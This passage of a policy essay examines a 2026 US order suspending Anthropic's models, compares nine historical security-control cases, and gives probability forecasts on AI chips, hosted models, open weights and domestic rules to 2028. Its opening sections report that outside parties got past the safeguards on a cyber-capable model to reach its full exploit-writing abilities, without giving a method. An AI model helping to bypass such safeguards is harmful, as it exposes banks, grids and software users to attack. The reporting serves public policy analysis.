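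That afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The department cited a power to control emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence, but did not explain which military uses it feared.

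Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The rule targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access too, much as the old encryption rules had left them with weak software. The government had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

It was doubtful that using a model over the internet counted as an export, because someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three Commerce opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable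 an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including Russia and China, while the letter applied to all foreigners.

The government could argue that access to a model can give away some of the technology, because a competitor can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also suggests that an answer might be controlled technology if it helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter covered the models, not particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

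### The case for the order and the case against

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and someone had bypassed part of them within days. Officials could reasonably fear a worse bypass, and that a hostile intelligence service might need only a short time to find flaws in banks or power grids. Judging by Kimi K3's results a month later, Chinese open-weight models could not yet have replaced what the order withheld. A government can also cut off access to a model that runs on a company's own computers, unlike software that anyone can copy.

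Officials said they had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the workaround, according to Semafor, which could not establish what evidence they had.

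Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported later tests of other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an older Chinese model. If these results are right, the order did not deny adversaries anything that Amazon's researchers had obtained. The tests do not rule out a more serious, undiscovered bypass, but the same worry would apply to any powerful model, and Anthropic argued that applying such a standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

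The order also harmed security by taking the models away from people who were using them to repair software, and from foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the safeguards. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute said that if the aim was defence, the government had "scored an own goal". CEPA points out that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

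Rozenshtein objected most to the lack of a standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Sacks denied any link between the two disputes. Because the government had published no test for when a model is too dangerous, outsiders could not tell whether it was reacting to Fable 5 or to Anthropic.

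### Rivals and allies

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. Such models can't be trained in a day or two, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising, but it gave the developers a persuasive new argument for their models.

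Some European politicians made the same argument. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now as essential as electricity and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern and rejected the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but European customers still lost access to the models.

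Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries can afford to build a leading AI model, so in the short run the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, will probably benefit most.

### The end of the order

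On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for that model. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, seen by Reuters and described by DW, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

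Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials more early access to powerful models and computing power for testing them. None of the published terms kept foreigners from using Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns about foreign nationals. The government seems to have used the nationality rule mainly as leverage over the company's safeguards.

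OpenAI accepted limits on its next model without being ordered to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed it was doing so at the government's request. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its position voluntary, though it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the arrangement when they describe it as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned a wider release for 9 July.

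OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models, so refusing the request would have been risky. As with satellite images of the Iran war, officials got the restriction they wanted by asking for it, so there was no order to challenge in court.

### China's own controls

China, like the United States, has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it could restrict future generations of Chinese models. Countries that count on Chinese open-weight models in case Washington withholds American ones could then lose that fallback. Beijing might change its policy if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

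Even so, users of an open-weight model would lose less at first than Fable 5's customers, who in June lost access within hours. Copies of the open-weight model that users had already downloaded would keep working and would only gradually fall behind newer models.

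## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for AI

Security claims won something in all nine cases, but good evidence that the resulting policies protected anyone is much rarer.

| Case | Claim, and who made it | Available abroad? | Did it win, and for how long? | Did it protect security? | Did it harm security? | Which firms gained or lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T and Qualcomm | Blocking; Defense Department and the firms | Not AT&T's network; 5G had foreign suppliers | 1956: mostly, 26 years. 1981: no. 2019: a one-year stay | Unproven | Possibly, by shutting out other suppliers | AT&T and Qualcomm gained; competitors lost |
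| Encryption exports | Control; NSA | Increasingly | Yes, about 50 years, until 2000 | Partly, by delay | Yes, through weak products | RSA gained; most US software firms lost |
| Access to encrypted data | Control; FBI, British ministers | Yes | Clipper: about 3 years. US wiretap law: since 1994. British notices: since about 2025 | Clipper: hardly. Wiretap law: probably | Yes, through Salt Typhoon | Phone-hacking firms gained |
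| Satellite images | Control; Defense and State departments | Rarely in 1994, often by 2020 | Licence limits: since the 1990s, looser from 2020. Iran hold: about 3 months | Unproven | Probably, by encouraging foreign suppliers | Airbus and other foreign firms gained |
| Satellite exports | Control; Congress | Yes, from Europe | Yes, 15 years | Partly; it helped end China's commercial launches | Yes, through lost sales | Alcatel and Astrium gained; US makers lost |
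| Biological weapons inspections | Blocking; US government | Not applicable | Yes, 25 years so far | Unproven | Possibly; Russian laboratories escaped inspection too | No clear winner |
| Pathogen research and biotechnology | Control; Congress and White House | Yes | Registration: since 2002. Funding ban: since July 2026 | Unproven | Probably, by slowing medical research | Illumina may gain; BGI and MGI lose |
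| AI regulation | Blocking by companies and White House; exemption by EU governments | Yes, with a short lag | Congress: no. EU exemption: since 2024 | Unproven | Unproven | Little change so far |
| AI chips and models | Control; Commerce and Defense departments | Rarely, for the best ones | Chips: 4 years so far. Fable 5: 18 days. Pentagon ban: 9 months so far | Chips: probably, by delay. Others: little evidence | Yes, by helping foreign rivals | Huawei gained; Nvidia and Anthropic lost |

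Nine cases are too few for statistics, especially since American officials from the same few agencies made most of the claims. Several cases also combine decisions that had different outcomes, and "unproven" covers both policies that may have worked in secret and policies that achieved nothing. But the cases can still be evidence against a plausible explanation, and they suggest that a policy can survive for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

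### Foreign availability

Whether buyers could get a technology from other countries is a fairly good guide to whether controlling it protected security. European companies supplied substitutes for American satellites and radar images, and by the late 1990s a determined buyer could get strong encryption almost anywhere. But in 2022 no foreign company could match Nvidia's best chips, and losing them hurt Chinese developers. Encryption in the mid-1990s is a partial exception, because the American controls still gave the NSA some time even though hundreds of foreign products existed.

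Availability is much less useful for predicting whether a government will adopt a control. Congress put satellites on the Munitions List although European manufacturers were already selling them. The Dutch government demanded an export licence for the bird flu paper even though drafts had already circulated among reviewers.

A capable foreign rival makes controls look futile, but it strengthens blocking claims by making it seem more urgent to spare domestic firms from regulation. The Defense Department cited competition from Huawei to defend Qualcomm, and AI companies now make a similar argument about China. If Chinese models keep improving, the case for controlling American models should weaken and calls to deregulate them should grow.

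### Supply bottlenecks

When only a few suppliers can perform a stage of production, that bottleneck lets a government restrict the technology by regulating a handful of companies. Advanced chips are the best example. During the 2001 war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon could keep sharp commercial satellite images secret by buying the output of one satellite. Fable 5 also had a bottleneck, because it ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented.

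A bottleneck helps a control work, but a control can survive without one. The controls on encryption software lasted for decades even though it had no bottleneck. In AT&T's case, the bottleneck became an argument for leaving the company alone, because the armed forces had no other supplier.

Officials can also misjudge a bottleneck. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the 2022 chip rules. Officials underestimated how much developers could do by combining many weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on limiting the speed of the links between chips, a speed that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. An AI expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a sceptical study of export controls, estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. The extra chips are expensive, but a rich company can afford them.

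### Organised opposition

How long a policy lasted depended heavily on who opposed it. A small software lobby failed to defeat the encryption controls in 1994, but an internet industry succeeded in 1999. Security researchers and companies made the Commerce Department withdraw its 2015 rule on hacking tools, and satellite operators made NOAA drop its 2019 plan. Nvidia got the block on the H20 reversed in about three months.

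Satellite manufacturers are the main exception. They had money and a good case, but in Congress fear of helping China outweighed both for years. Anthropic, with little public support from other large AI developers, also failed to overturn one of the Pentagon's two designations.

Opposition can also come from outside industry. Republican governors opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed it despite industry lobbying.

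Organised opposition explains whether a policy survived, but it doesn't show whether the policy worked, because exporters complain about effective controls as well as useless ones. Nvidia would have lobbied to export its H20 chip whether or not the controls on it worked.

### Open evidence

Weak claims did worse when outsiders could check them. Judge Greene gave the Defense Department's 1981 study less weight because it relied so heavily on AT&T. The National Research Council's members saw secret evidence about encryption and concluded that the public could debate the policy without it. The judges who granted Qualcomm's stay, on the other hand, had officials' predictions about 5G and little means of testing them. (They also had ordinary legal reasons to grant it.)

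Public evidence did not reliably determine which side won. The encryption controls lasted more than three years after the council's report. In the biological weapons talks, anyone could examine the American argument that inspectors would struggle to detect cheating. That argument held up fairly well, and even some supporters of the protocol accepted it. Outside checking is therefore more useful for improving decisions than for predicting them.

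### Expiry dates

NOAA's 2020 rule is the only case in which a built-in expiry date clearly worked. It made most new restrictions on satellite images temporary, and 39 of them were gone three years later. The 1999 satellite law had no expiry date and lasted 15 years.

Other expiry dates achieved little. American export licensing continued for 17 years after its main statute expired, and the European Union has renewed its temporary rule on scanning messages. An expiry date probably changes very little if officials can extend it with a routine signature. NOAA's rule differs because the department that wants a restriction has to justify keeping it.

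Some policies also ended quickly without one, including the order on Fable 5 and Planet's indefinite hold.

### When incumbents gained

Large American companies gained when a security policy protected their position at home. AT&T kept its equipment business, Qualcomm kept its licensing terms for a year, and Illumina may soon face fewer Chinese competitors. American companies usually lost when a policy limited what they could sell abroad. Software companies, satellite makers and Nvidia lost customers to foreign suppliers.

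This pattern has exceptions. RSA gained from an export control that favoured its algorithms. Anthropic lost business at home when the Pentagon turned against it, which helped its American rivals.

Since the 1980s, American officials have increasingly treated commercial success as part of national security. Krige and Daniels, in Issues in Science and Technology, trace the change to the rise of Japan's chip industry. In 1999 a Commerce Department official, William Reinsch, told Congress that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry". He may have been right, but his reasoning would make almost any loss of profit by a high-technology company a threat to the country. Officials could not use it to distinguish a firm the armed forces need from one that merely wants protection. A better test is whether the armed forces need that particular firm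 or only its product, which a competitor might also supply.

### CoCom and hidden successes

The nine cases probably make security controls look worse than they are, because failures leave more evidence than successes. A control that keeps a component out of a missile causes no lawsuit or congressional hearing, and it leaves historians little to write about. Controls can also look better than they are, because an agency can claim secret successes that nobody can check.

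CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War, is the longest test of high-technology controls, and scholars disagree about whether it worked. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although most of their article describes leaks in the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its aim was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but that the result is less clear if the aim was only to keep a Western lead in military technology.

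Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the embargo. The economist Philip Hanson judged that it "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. But the department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had shrunk to four to six years a decade later, because the Soviet Union was acquiring so much Western technology. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from officials with a stake in export controls.

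The leaks were serious. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were trying to obtain foreign technology. CoCom's 17 members granted thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, and only the United States controlled re-exports. In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools that made its submarines quieter.

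The Soviet economy made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. If Soviet industry could not use Western machines properly, CoCom deserves less credit for the Western lead. But the embargo may have contributed to this, since a smuggled machine often comes without anyone to install or repair it.

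CoCom therefore suggests that an export control can still delay a rival for some time even if some technology gets through, particularly if the rival is inefficient. China is likely to be a harder target, according to both studies, because its companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of the CoCom countries' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

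### Nuclear controls

Nuclear weapons offer stronger evidence of hidden success. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have been able to make or acquire them, but the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024) counts only ten that did, one of which later gave them up.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why part of this success is hard to see. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other countries from starting one. Studies of only the countries under sanctions will find mostly failures because they leave out the countries that were deterred. Reviewers for ISSF, an academic forum, broadly accepted a later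 book that makes this argument.

The same bias could affect studies of technology controls. Researchers can count the sales that Nvidia lost, but not the weapons projects that nobody started because the chips were too hard to get. Deterrence probably explains less of what chip controls achieve than of what nuclear controls achieve, though, because a country that wants a bomb can choose not to try, while few large countries will choose to do without AI.

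Sharing civilian nuclear technology may also have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. American officials made a similar argument about dependence when they approved H200 sales to China. That argument is weaker for chips because Beijing discouraged its companies from relying on American ones.

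### How far AI resembles the precedents

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks the best model for governing AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear governance might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. The voluntary standards engineers use to govern the internet might suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is both dangerous and cheap, he looks to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves at Asilomar. He treats encryption mainly as a warning that governments should be wary of any policy that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

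Vermeer's warning applies well to published model weights, which spread as easily as PGP did. But a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, while nobody can rebuild a leading AI model without enormous computing power. Governments therefore have a chance to act before a developer publishes a model, a chance they rarely had with encryption.

Hosted models, which run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, don't fit Vermeer's scheme. He groups model weights with other intangibles that are hard to control, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of one letter. Commercial satellite imagery is a closer precedent, because the supplier can cut off every customer at once. Planet's customers could keep the pictures they already had, but users of a hosted model can't keep using it after they are cut off.

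Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the comparison, several of which treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments can monitor. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that some fit in a shoebox. Unlike with uranium, a company can also rent chips on another continent and use them remotely.

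AI is changing much faster than the earlier technologies did. CoCom's officials measured their lead in years, while the American lead in AI may be a few months. NOAA's three-year limit on temporary conditions would outlast several generations of models. A short delay is therefore more useful in AI than it was in satellites, and a slow review does more harm. Hatz points out that the most relevant historical comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

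The most capable models also pose a different danger from encryption, which mostly hid information. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help carry out an attack, which makes it more like a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 Vermeer thought scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones, but models like Mythos have since made the danger from cyberattacks much more specific. Delaying wider access to such models could be more useful than delay was for the NSA, but only if defenders keep access in the meantime.

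All these comparisons are limited because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. Nuclear weapons appeared only once, at the end of a world war. Hatz argues that an analogy can still be useful when it fails, because working out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI shows what a better one needs. For example, inspectors cannot detect chips as they detect uranium, which is a reason to make tracking part of each chip sale.

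### Predictions for chips

The predictions for AI run to the end of 2028, and their percentages are rough judgements. The United States will very probably still require licences to sell its best AI chips to China (90%). The rules will probably cover more countries or activities than they do now (75%). CoCom's lists grew too, because politicians gained little from seeming lenient and officials had a reason to extend the rules each time someone found a new way around them.

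The chip rules are already growing in this way. By August 2026 American officials were mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips in data centres abroad. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and gives companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get them, as reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

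The new rule controls where the chips go. The department's power over remote use is less certain, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes a perceived gap in that power, which the House tried to close in January 2026. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Smuggling is another problem. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so Taiwan's figures for exports to China leave out servers that pass through Malaysia. Many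 of these are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that a large share are AI machines.

Officials have also undercut the controls. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that he had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. The administration also reportedly allowed H20 sales in 2025 partly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, and trading away a control in this way gives allies less reason to enforce it.

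Chip controls will therefore probably leave Chinese developers with less computing power than American ones, but no more than about a year behind in overall ability (70%). A gap of two years or more would suggest that the controls work better than CoCom's record implies. A Chinese model trained on Chinese chips at the scale of the largest American ones would show that chip supply was no longer the bottleneck. If China bought large numbers of H200s and its progress did not speed up, a shortage of chips was probably never its main problem.

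### Predictions for hosted models

The US government will probably restrict or delay access to at least one more American hosted model on security grounds (85%). Cutting off a hosted model is quick, and officials have already done it once by order and once by request. The next restriction is more likely to come through a request or a negotiated promise than a formal order (70%), as happened with Planet's images and GPT-5.6. Two years of stronger releases without any restriction would count against the first prediction, and a run of formal orders based on published criteria would count against the second.

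Congress could make formal orders more common. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bill that would let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems themselves, which would settle much of the legal doubt about the Fable 5 order. The think tank warns that such controls could slow AI development in the United States.

Each restriction on general access will probably last less than six months (75%), because foreign or open-weight models will soon offer similar abilities and customers will complain in the meantime. A restriction that lasted more than a year while no competitor caught up would show that hosted models give governments more lasting power than satellite images did.

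Each restriction also gives foreign governments a reason to avoid American-hosted models. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use it on its own terms, because no supplier can take it away. Grogan had the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in mind, but a European ministry could make the same argument about models that Washington can restrict.

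### Predictions for open weights

No government will manage to withdraw a popular open-weight model after its developer publishes it (95%). Officials could remove it from the main websites, but copies would remain easy to find. The prediction would be wrong if researchers outside the government could no longer get a working copy a few months after a ban.

Control before publication is more realistic but still unlikely. There is perhaps a 25% chance that the United States will require a licence to publish the weights of some highly capable models. Such a rule would face a First Amendment challenge like Bernstein's, though a court might see weights as less like speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read. A serious attack using an open-weight model would make the rule much more likely.

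An American licence requirement would probably not protect much for long if Chinese developers kept publishing similar models (80%). It would mainly move users to Chinese models, as the satellite rules moved customers to Alcatel. The strongest evidence against this prediction would be China limiting publication too, whether by agreement or on its own. If American open-weight models stayed more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, that would also count against it, because the requirement would then withhold something buyers could not get elsewhere.

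### Predictions for domestic rules

Congress will probably not pass a broad ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them (80%). Supporters tried this in 2025, using the security argument and backed by the largest companies and a sympathetic president, but almost every senator voted against it. A narrower bargain that limits state laws in exchange for some federal duties on developers has about an even chance of passing. If Congress passed a broad ban with no new duties, that would be strong evidence against the view that organised opposition matters more than the security argument.

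The national-security argument will probably keep working better with the executive branch and in urgent court hearings than in Congress. The next dispute could again be about antitrust. The Justice Department has launched an investigation of Nvidia, according to a caption in Johnson's article. If it sued Nvidia, the company or the Defense Department would probably (75%) argue that a weaker Nvidia would help China. The Qualcomm case suggests that this argument could delay a remedy but would be unlikely to win the case alone. A judge who dismissed such a suit mainly on security grounds would go further than any court did for AT&T or Qualcomm.

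### Predictions for military exemptions

The European Union will very probably keep its exemption for military and national-security AI (95%), because national governments wanted it and would have to agree to remove it. Other broad AI safety laws will probably exempt military and intelligence uses too (85%). If a major country applied such a law fully to its intelligence services, that would be evidence against the second forecast.

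There is little evidence for these predictions, since only one of the nine cases contains a clear exemption claim. The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous pathogen research is evidence against them, because it does not exempt national-security projects.

Arms-control treaties, unlike safety laws, are meant to limit military activity. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the START I treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch certain sites on each other's territory around the clock. Both governments accepted this because each wanted to watch the other. A treaty on military AI is therefore possible in principle, but software would be much harder for inspectors to count than missiles. A binding agreement between the United States and China with inspections of military AI is very unlikely by the end of 2028 (3%).

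Courts could still narrow the European exemption, most likely in a case about a private company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service. These systems are secret, which makes a case hard to bring, so there is perhaps a 15% chance of such a ruling by the end of 2028.
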